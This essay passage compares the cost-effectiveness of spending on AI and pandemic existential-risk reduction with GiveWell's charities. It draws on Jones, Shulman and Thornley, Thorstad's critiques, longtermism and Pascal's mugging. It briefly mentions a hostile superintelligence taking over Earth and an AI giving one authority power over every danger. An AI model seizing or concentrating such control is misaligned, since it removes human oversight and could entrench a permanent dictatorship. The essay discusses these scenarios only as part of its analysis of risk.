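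The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of how much the measures would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and on their own estimate of the danger it is fairly low, since the measures would have to remove only about a twentieth of the risk. But if the true risk were a tenth of what they think, the measures would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same reduction. On the cautious valuation, the programme's costs exceed its benefits if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

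Most of the money would go to biosecurity. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3 percent of the itemized costs. They also have a second argument for the pandemic measures, which relies on past pandemics instead of forecasts of unprecedented events and so has no equivalent for AI. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering their yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost.

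A programme can pass this test and still be a poor choice for a donor. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people saves five million lives worldwide on average. If the programme costs $400 billion, that is $80,000 a life. A government that values each citizen's life at $7 million or more would find this cheap, but it is many times what GiveWell's charities need to save a child. Shulman and Thornley give good reasons for the United States to spend more on preventing catastrophes, but they do not claim that poverty is a rounding error, and their figures suggest that it is not.

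### Jones on how much to spend against AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same idea to AI alone. He starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's economic output to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year.

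His rule for the best level of spending is

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, s is the share of income spent on reducing it, η is the percentage by which it falls when that spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, V is about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

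In his full model, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk over the next decade if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Half of that risk cannot be removed at any price, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the starting risk is 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions, and the best share averaged 8.1 percent. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

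These shares look much too high by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In return, the risk of extinction would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be that the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as only one. With that corrected, his baseline assumptions would justify no spending, since even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

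That does not rule out spending, because how much the money would lower the risk is a guess. Under Jones's baseline, the first $310 billion, or 1 percent of a year's US output, lowers the risk by only about 0.0035 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower the risk from a wider set of dangers by almost thirty times as much. A simpler test, which avoids the problem with the units, is to value each life at $10 million. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is then worth about $330 billion to 330 million Americans, so spending 1 percent of output for one year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.01 points.

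Someone who accepts the AI specialists' figures may find such a cut easy to believe. It is harder to believe on the superforecasters' figures, because 0.38 percent by 2100 is about 0.05 percent per decade, so the money would have to remove a fifth of the decade's risk. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said he could not give the right number for spending but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He puts it at 1 percent of output or more, which is over $310 billion a year. Spending a few billion is much easier to justify, since a small programme can fund the most promising ideas first.

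### What people would give up by stopping

People alive today might also gain a great deal from AI, and a measure that delays AI delays those gains. Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for them.

He compares a world without advanced AI, where consumption grows by 2 percent a year, with one where AI raises growth to 10 percent but may kill everyone at the outset. The highest risk of extinction worth taking depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

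| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing, and economists usually assume a γ above 1. In the other rows, even unlimited wealth is hardly worth a risk of a few percent, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money and would lose everything by dying. Longer lives would justify a much larger risk, because a person who expects to live 100 years, and could expect 200 with AI's help, is risking years of life to gain more of them. Jones's model includes people born later, but the same table applies to someone who counts only the living and discounts the future by 1 percent a year.

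*The Economics of p(doom)* sets a much lower limit on acceptable risk. Assuming growth of 30 percent a year, a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, it finds AI worth developing only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. If the risk keeps rising as people get richer, it finds that AI is never worth developing. The AI specialists' estimate of 3 percent is below Jones's limit for 10 percent growth when γ is 2, but above it when γ is 3. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is above the 0.28 percent limit. More accurate forecasts of AI would not resolve the disagreement, because the two models assign different values to lives and wealth.

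Jones's assumption about longer lives also implies that delaying AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented. If AI would immediately halve a death rate of 1 percent a year, each year of waiting would mean about 41 million more deaths among 8.3 billion people. If only deaths count, a one-year pause would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least half a percentage point. Hardly anyone expects medical benefits to arrive so fast, and if they came more slowly, a pause would lead to fewer deaths. Jones notes that his model leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the danger has fallen. The model also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as exactly as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, which many people would dispute.

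### From the size of a risk to what effort changes

A donor needs to know the marginal effect, meaning how much an extra unit of money or work would change the death toll. The size of a problem is a poor guide to this. Malaria's 610,000 deaths occurred despite a large and successful effort against the disease, which WHO estimates prevented another million deaths in 2024.

Gowers's example from October 2026, in which a 0.1-point cut in the risk saves more than eight million lives on average, describes such a change. But he presents the cut as hypothetical and gives no evidence that mathematicians can achieve it. Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the institute Gowers advises, concedes that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term, but he thinks the danger calls for everyone to help.

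The cost per life saved makes it possible to compare such a cut with bednets. GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. At that price, $1 million saves about 333 lives. To do as well among 8.3 billion people, $1 million of AI safety work must lower the risk of extinction by

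333 / 8,300,000,000 ≈ 0.000004 percentage points

That is a 1 in 25 million chance of saving everyone. Gowers's cut in risk would match the charities' cost-effectiveness at a price of about $25 billion, up from about $18 billion using GiveWell's 2015 figure.

The table puts Shulman and Thornley's estimates and Jones's assumption in the same terms and counts lives worldwide, although both works calculate the benefits for Americans.

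| Programme | Effect on the risk | Lives saved per $1 million | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's charities | – | 333 | $3,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's measures, their preferred estimate | 0.5 points for $400 billion | 63 | $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's measures, their cautious estimate | 0.1 points for $400 billion | 13 | $80,000 |
| Jones's baseline, first 1% of a year's US output | 0.0035 points for $310 billion | 0.9 | $1.1 million |

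None of these programmes saves lives as cheaply as GiveWell's charities do. But the programmes are very large, and most of the measures on Shulman and Thornley's list are against pandemics. Shulman and Thornley cautiously estimate that the whole list would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the $10 billion they set aside for AI achieved two thirds of that reduction alone, it would save lives as cheaply as the charities do. They don't estimate what share of the reduction would come from the AI spending.

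Advocates can make a better case by starting from how small the field is. 80,000 Hours thinks that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. If each costs $300,000 a year, a figure invented for this example, the field costs $300 million a year, enough to save 100,000 lives through GiveWell's charities. To match that, a year of the field's work has to lower the risk of extinction by 0.0012 percentage points. That is one part in 2,500 of the risk if the risk is 3 percent, or one part in about 300 if it is 0.38 percent. Neither reduction sounds impossible for 1,000 specialists.

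But sounding possible is weak evidence. Kaufman objected in 2015 that work on extinction risk can't be tested in a trial the way bednets can, and that objection still applies. Researchers can test whether a technique makes a model more honest or easier to switch off, but they still have to guess how much that lowers the chance of a disaster. If the guess is wrong by a factor of 100, what looks like the best use of money may be a mediocre one.

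A good average return also doesn't show how much the next researcher will add. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 percent. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, and so would early detection that halves the chance of an outbreak becoming an existential catastrophe. Once either is in place, though, the other removes only a quarter of a point. They expect returns to fall steeply as spending rises. Spending on AI safety may still bring high returns, but they will not stay high if governments adopt anything like Jones's budget.

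### Ranking by scale, neglectedness and tractability

Since direct estimates are so uncertain, 80,000 Hours ranks problems by three features that are easier to judge. Scale is how much harm the problem does or might do. Neglectedness is how little money and work it already receives. Tractability, which the guide calls solvability, is how much progress extra effort would bring. If the features are defined carefully, multiplying them gives the good done per extra dollar:

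(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase ÷ extra dollar)

Extra money can do far more good when a problem is neglected. 80,000 Hours puts all spending on climate change at about $1.6 trillion a year and spending on preventing the worst pandemics at under $10 billion. An extra $1 billion would raise the climate total by about 0.06 percent and the pandemic total by at least 10 percent. If the two problems were equally large and tractable, the money would do at least 160 times as much good against pandemics. Through this kind of reasoning, 80,000 Hours shifted its focus from global poverty in 2009 to factory farming, then to pandemics and AI. It now ranks the risks from advanced AI first, partly because of their effect on future generations, which a count of living people leaves out.

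For AI, neglectedness is harder to measure than the figure of 1,000 people suggests. Companies also pay engineers to make their models follow instructions, and some of that work makes a disaster less likely. Counting it would make the field look larger and the effect of one more person smaller. A problem may also be neglected because nobody has found anything useful to do about it. The formula includes tractability to account for this, but tractability is the feature with the least evidence in the case of AI.

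80,000 Hours reports that the comparison of health treatments that inspired its founders contained errors, which overstated the effect of the top treatment. After correction, the best treatments were still the best, but by a smaller margin. The highest estimate on a list is likely to be an overestimate. Overestimates are likely to be more common for AI projects, because nobody can test them in trials as researchers tested the health treatments. An AI project that looks ten times as good as bednets on paper may therefore be no better.

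A project may even increase the danger. Matthews's worry about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI applies more widely, because research that makes a model more obedient also makes it easier to sell, and the profits pay for more powerful models. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it would lower the risk by 0.002 points, a fifth of what its supporters hope for. If the possible harm were twice as large as the possible benefit, the project would instead raise the risk by an average of 0.002 points.

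Safety projects could bring dangerous AI closer, which is a reason to choose them carefully. This concern is stronger for funding a company that builds powerful models than for studying how those models fail. Malaria work can also backfire, because heavy use of a drug helps resistant parasites spread. WHO reports confirmed or suspected partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the main treatments, in at least eight African countries. Scientists can detect resistance in patients' blood and doctors can change the drugs they prescribe, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a safety project has brought dangerous AI closer.

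## Weighing the loss when future generations count

The attendees who called global poverty a "rounding error" in 2015 were counting people who have not been born. Nick Bostrom had given their argument its modern form in two papers. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argued that every delay in settling space wastes an enormous number of possible lives, but that extinction would waste all of them, so safety matters more than speed. "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) included a deliberately cautious calculation, which Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reconstructs. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, that makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save

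10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8

or a hundred million lives, on average. Bostrom's far larger estimate of 10^52 lives (a 1 followed by 52 zeros) adds the settlement of space and minds that run on computers.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill built on this in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021). They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They estimate that early work to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per life saved. For AI, they suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. If ten billion people would live in each of the next 10,000 centuries without the catastrophe, that works out at $1 per life.

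### Thorstad's three mistakes

David Thorstad, who also doubts that AI systems are likely to seek power, argues in a paper that calculations like these exaggerate the value of preventing extinction. He grants, for the sake of argument, that every happy future life counts in full and that people should maximize expected value. The journal *Ethics* published a version of the paper as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

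One mistake is to confuse the risk in a single century with cumulative risk, the chance that extinction happens at any time over a long period. Bostrom's multiplication requires a cut in the cumulative risk over a billion years, but people today can mainly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. If the risk per century is a constant r, the chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For this chance to reach even 1 in 100 million, r must be below about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million.) Toby Ord's estimate for the coming century, one in six, is about 90,000 times as high. Cutting cumulative risk by even 1 in 100 million therefore requires millions of generations to be far more careful than this one. One century with a 10 percent risk adds about as much danger as 100,000 centuries at one in a million.

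The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything a project does not address. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to remove 1 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life, below the roughly $100 that Thorstad takes as the benchmark for the best health charities. But humanity may avoid a biological catastrophe and still die out in a war. With a total risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme also reduces risk in the current century alone, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000.

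This correction weakens the case for work on AI less. The method behind those figures puts the biological risk at no more than 0.014 percent a century, out of a total of 20 percent. In Ord's estimates, AI accounts for about 60 percent of the total. If $250 billion removed 1 percent of this century's AI risk, it would add 0.6 percent of a century of human life. For ten billion people, that is six billion years of life, at about $42 per year. On these assumptions, AI work would be more than twice as good as the charities, but the charities would be far from a rounding error. The 1 percent is only a guess, as it was in the original calculation.

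The third mistake concerns population. Estimates such as 10^16 describe how many people a place could support, but people in rich societies have far fewer children than they could feed. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children each, down from more than five in 1965, and many countries are well below the two or so needed to keep a population steady. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion people would ever be born after today, compared with the 50 million billion in the future MacAskill had described.

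Groups that have large families might eventually make up most of the population and reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often do not share their parents' views on family size. He also doubts that technology will help, since birth rates fell even as washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment arrived. Both replies are reasonable, but they concern the next few centuries, and nobody has evidence about family size thousands of years from now.

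The size of a future population in space depends on how people choose to live. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilization that, a thousand years from now, starts spreading in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, preventing extinction does more good than health programmes if the risk of extinction is below about 1.34 percent per century. Thorstad changed one assumption, so that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, and the limit fell to 0.145 percent. He adds that digital minds designed to multiply would be much more likely than humans to fill the available space. Anyone who relies on the largest estimates is therefore mostly counting digital minds, and has to believe that such minds can have lives worth living.

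### Why a higher risk does not make safety more valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model to reach a surprising result. Suppose that each century humanity survives has a value v, and that each century brings the same risk of extinction, r. The future is then worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

That is only four times the value of a century if the risk is 20 percent, but 999 times if the risk is 0.1 percent.

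Now suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gains this century's value, v, and the value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The benefit is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of removing a tenth of this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, removing a tenth of it removes more danger, but the people saved can also expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent, and removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

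In this model, the value of removing a given fraction of the extinction risk does not depend on how large the risk is, although most people would expect the case for prevention to be strongest when the risk is high. If the reduction is measured in percentage points, a higher risk weakens the case, since a cut of 0.1 points is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2 percent as when it is 20 percent.

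A tenth of a century for ten billion people is still a large gain, at 100 billion years of life. But a programme that lowered the risk by a trillionth of its level would do less good than saving one person. Arguments like Bostrom's, that almost any reduction in risk does more good than almost anything else, therefore fail if the risk stays constant and high.

Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same reduction is worth 4.5 centuries. If value doesn't grow, but people today could lower the risk by a tenth in every century, including this one, the benefit would be about 0.56 of a century.

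### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If it survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

Suppose the risk is r this century and s in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/s, so the benefit of removing a fraction f of this century's risk is

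f × r × v/s

With r at 20 percent, f at 10 percent and s at 0.1 percent, the benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × v/0.001, or the value of twenty centuries. If the risk stayed at 20 percent, the benefit would be the value of a tenth of a century. Assuming that the risk falls to 0.1 percent therefore makes the benefit 200 times larger.

The danger also has to pass quickly. The table gives the benefit, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's 20 percent risk. The figures in the first column follow from the formula above, and the rest are Thorstad's. (At one point his text gives 160 centuries where his formula and table give 16.)

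| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, she should do almost anything to survive until then. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

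The next table shows what this means for the "rounding error" claim. It uses Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI spending, that $1 billion lowers this century's risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Except in the first and last rows, it also assumes ten billion lives in each century.

| Who counts and what happens later | Lives saved per $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 8.3 billion people alive today | 83,000 | $12,000 |
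| Future people too; risk stays at 20% a century | 500,000 | $2,000 |
| Risk falls to 1% after this century | 10 million | $100 |
| Risk falls to 0.1% after this century | 100 million | $10 |
| No further risk for a million years | 1 billion | $1 |
| No further risk, but only 30 billion more births | 383,000 | $2,600 |

GiveWell's charities save a life for about $3,000. They would be a rounding error only if AI work were about 200 times as good, saving a life for less than $15. Only two rows of the table meet that test, and both assume a large population and a very low risk. If Geruso and Spears are right about births, AI work is about as good as bednets even if humanity never faces another danger. The table is a rough guide, because it ignores any benefit to later generations from saving a child today, and because the 1 in 100,000 figure is an untested judgement.

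### Whether the risk will fall

People who expect the risk to fall have given several reasons. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow out of recklessness by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this explanation lacks detail. He points out that a country with 5 percent of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it began to act for everyone. That would help, but the argument needs the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

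In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a sensible society spends a growing share of its income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he objects that in the model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. The result also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others, and current spending gives little reason for confidence.

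Space settlement is a third possibility, because people on one planet could survive a disaster on another. It would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates that these make up a tiny part of the total risk. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth would probably not leave a colony on Mars alone.

Thorstad mentions the argument that matters most for AI in a footnote but doesn't pursue it. A powerful AI under good control might prevent plagues, wars and attacks by other AIs, perhaps by giving one authority the means to manage every serious danger. Building such an AI would be a one-time risk, like surgery, rather than a daily risk, like a dangerous job. Someone who fears superintelligence already believes that AI could be powerful enough to do this, so the argument is a natural one for people who make the "rounding error" claim.

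Thorstad says the questions this argument raises are too difficult to address in one paper, which leaves a gap in his case. But the argument works only if the AI would remove almost every other threat and stay safe for thousands of years, through every later change to its design. An authority that nobody could remove might also be a permanent dictatorship, which is itself an existential catastrophe.

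### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

Other critics of Thorstad say they do not need to show that the risk will probably fall. He quotes two of them in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a blog post from December 2025. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 lives a 0.01 percent chance of being right, which leaves 10^48 expected lives. Lowering the risk by 1 part in 10^20 would then save 10^28 lives. Even if Thorstad's corrections made that number a hundred times smaller, it would still be far more than any health charity could save.

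The value of a 1 percent chance that the risk falls after this century depends on how far it would fall. In the earlier example, removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk is worth a tenth of a century if the risk never falls. A 1 percent chance that it later falls to 0.1 percent raises the average benefit to only about 0.3 centuries. A 1 percent chance that it falls to one in a million raises the benefit to about 200 centuries. In the second case, the conclusion depends almost entirely on a future that the person making the calculation considers very unlikely.

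Thorstad answers that people can always name another remote possibility. He imagines a dictator called Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time. If that scenario also got a 1 percent chance, survival might look like a bad thing, so the probabilities need evidence. He argues that the strongest version of the time of perils combines several bold claims: the risk is very high now, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for a million years or longer. He sees no reason to assume that the chance of all these claims being true is anywhere near 1 percent.

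He also warns that repeating this move quickly shrinks the expected number of lives. Each time an advocate defends a doubtful premise by giving it a 1 percent chance, the number falls by a factor of 100. Seven such premises would reduce Greaves and MacAskill's 10^14 lives to a single life, even before multiplying by the small change in risk. Thirteen would still leave 100 of Bentham's Bulldog's 10^28 lives, which is why advocates so often return to the most extreme estimates.

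In a comment under the post, Chappell replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works. He pointed out that *High risk, low reward* had called the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, and that an unproven hypothesis can still deserve a probability of 1 percent or more. He also thinks the time of perils is far more credible than the dictator Carol. Chappell is right about the logic, and it would take great confidence to say that no society will ever control its own dangers. But his reply doesn't settle what the probability should be, and a reader who chooses 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent will get an answer a hundred times smaller.

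### Whether people who never exist are a loss

The calculations so far assume that it is bad if people who could have lived never do. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, so adding a happy person makes the world better, just as making an existing person happier does. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Many philosophers who hold such views accept the intuition of neutrality, which is that creating an extra happy person is neither good nor bad in itself.

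Everyday judgements conflict on whether the interests of possible people count. A couple who decide not to have a child do not seem to have wronged the child they might have had, even if it would have been happy. But if they knew that a child would live in constant agony, they would have a strong reason not to have it, although that child does not exist either. Someone who counts the misery of possible people but not their happiness has to explain the difference.

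*High risk, low reward* describes a well-known test from Derek Parfit, in which one war kills 99 percent of humanity and another kills everyone. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse. At today's population, it would kill about 83 million more people, or 1 percent of the total. Anyone who agrees with Parfit must therefore think extinction is bad for some reason besides the number of deaths. That reason could be the loss of future lives, but it could also be the end of every culture, science and family line, which is a loss to people alive now who care about those things. The test therefore shows that extinction is especially bad, but not that the loss grows with each of the 10^16 people who would never be born.

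Rejecting the total view has a larger effect than any of Thorstad's corrections. If possible people do not count at all, their number makes no difference, and the comparison returns to the first row of the cost table, where AI work costs $12,000 a life. Someone who is unsure which view is right could give the total view a 10 percent chance and multiply the number of future lives by that. The result is only ten times smaller, so it is still very large, but this method assumes that people should treat doubts about morality the same way as doubts about facts.

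### The charge that the arithmetic trivializes suffering

Some critics think the whole method is wrong. Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), argues that longtermists let the number of possible future people "drown out current moral problems". Her main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill ask whether warming could end humanity, conclude that it probably could not, and rank it below AI and engineered plagues. Crary considers this callous, because climate change is already killing people and driving them from their homes, and most of the victims are from groups that have long been mistreated.

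Crary credits another critic, Émile Torres, with stressing where this reasoning could lead. In Bostrom's calculation, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. Someone who took that literally might accept a hundred million deaths today to achieve that reduction. Crary acknowledges that some longtermists reject such sacrifices, but she thinks they offer very few safeguards against them.

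Greaves and MacAskill limit their argument about what people ought to do to cases where the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. It would cover giving money to AI safety instead of a museum, but not killing people. This limit answers Torres as far as Greaves and MacAskill's own argument goes, but it does not explain why a ban on killing should hold if the stakes really are astronomical.

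The charge that longtermists neglect the poor is harder to answer. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the longtermist Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and productive. He later added a note saying he did not think lives in rich countries were worth more in themselves, and that public health work should usually put the worse-off first. Crary replies that Beckstead has not withdrawn the reasoning. Under that reasoning, the importance of saving someone depends partly on what they contribute to later generations, so saving one person can take priority over saving another even if their lives are worth the same in themselves.

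Longtermists can say that a large future does not make a child's death from malaria any less terrible, and that they are only deciding where the next dollar will do the most good. MacAskill presents longtermism as an extension of the civil rights and women's suffrage movements, because future people also have no vote or voice. Some longtermists claim only that the far future is one moral priority among several, which leaves plenty of room to fund bednets, but someone who calls poverty a rounding error cannot use that defence.

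Crary's own position also has a drawback. She thinks that nobody can judge right action by adding up well-being from a detached point of view, so she considers the debate about neutrality empty. Her view would also rule out the calculations that favour bednets over less effective charities. A donor who has $3,000 and cares about both malaria and AI would have no way to compare them, although Crary would say that the donor should support movements for political change instead.

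Even longtermist arithmetic can justify taking smaller disasters seriously. Thorstad reports that if the population is going to shrink anyway, a war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by 1% to 10% as much as extinction would. In most forecasts, such disasters are also much more likely than extinction. Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, makes a similar point about poverty in a passage that Crary quotes. He writes that if this is a decisive moment in history, helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the outcome as almost anything else, and if it is not, the help will still have been worth giving. Nobody has measured how much a schoolchild in Malawi or an AI safety researcher changes the prospects of people a thousand years from now.

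## Deciding how much weight a very small probability deserves

In his 2015 article for Vox, Matthews imagined giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The gift might lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 10^−17, or it might lower it by only 10^−65. Multiplying each number by Bostrom's 10^52 future lives gives the number of lives saved on average:

10^52 × 10^−17 = 10^35

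10^52 × 10^−65 = 10^−13

If the donation reduces the probability of an AI catastrophe by 10^−17, it is the best use of money ever, but if it reduces it by 10^−65, it saves an expected ten-trillionth of a life. Matthews did not believe that anyone understood AI well enough to tell which figure was closer to the truth.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered him that month in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes*, arguing that doubt alone never justifies a number as small as that. He pictured a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. A tornado sucks the man into the air, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied for the presidency and that the dead man has won the lottery for the second week running. Multiplying Alexander's rough odds for these events gives

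10^−12 × 10^−16 × 10^−15 × 10^−4 × 10^−2 × 10^−16 = 10^−65

Alexander misread Matthews's number as 10^−66, so he thought the coincidences were ten times as likely as the gift's success, when the two probabilities are equal. He also went too far in claiming that nothing is ever that improbable, since any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10^−68. But people can calculate that probability because they know exactly how shuffling works. Someone who is unsure whether AI research helps has no similar basis for choosing a number so close to zero.

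A donor also doesn't need to tell 10^−17 from 10^−65. If bednets save a life for every $3,000, a $1,000 donation saves a third of a life. With 10^52 lives at stake, giving the $1,000 to MIRI does more good if it lowers the risk by more than about 3 × 10^−53, and almost any honest guess is higher than that. Alexander compares this with an 80,000 Hours estimate that an average doctor adds four years of healthy life a year by treating patients, but could add 300 by giving away a tenth of her salary. Donating would still add more even if the figure for treating patients were fifty times too low.

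His argument depends on the 10^52, however. The table shows what happens with smaller futures.

| Lives at stake | Cut in risk at which $1,000 matches bednets | Lives saved by a cut of 10^−17 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^52 (Bostrom's largest estimate) | 3 × 10^−53 | 10^35 |
| 10^16 (Bostrom's cautious estimate) | 3 × 10^−17 | 0.1 |
| 10^14 (Greaves and MacAskill) | 3 × 10^−15 | 0.001 |
| 8.3 billion (people alive today) | 4 × 10^−11 | 0.00000008 |

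In every row except the top one, the reduction in risk that Matthews called brilliant does less good than spending the same money on bednets. A donor who counts only living people would need to know whether her $1,000 lowers the risk by one part in a billion or one part in a trillion, which nobody knows. Alexander showed that Matthews's smaller number was absurd, but Matthews was right that the probabilities aren't known precisely enough to guide anyone who doesn't accept the largest estimates of how many people could live in the future.

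A donation can also change the risk very little even when no probability involved is tiny, if it is almost as likely to speed up dangerous AI as to prevent it. But those two probabilities would have to be extremely close for the difference to be only 10^−65.

### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of averting it

Matthews's other argument was about the wizard who demands $10 to avert extinction. In the passage that Ball reprinted, the wizard has a 10^−17 percent chance of telling the truth. That is a probability of 10^−19, so with 10^52 lives at stake the $10 saves 10^33 lives on average (the article gives 10^32). Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A swindler offers no evidence but promises a reward so vast that paying him looks worthwhile at any probability the victim will accept. One defence is to believe him less the more he promises. If a reward ten times as large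 is at least ten times less likely, he gains nothing by promising more.

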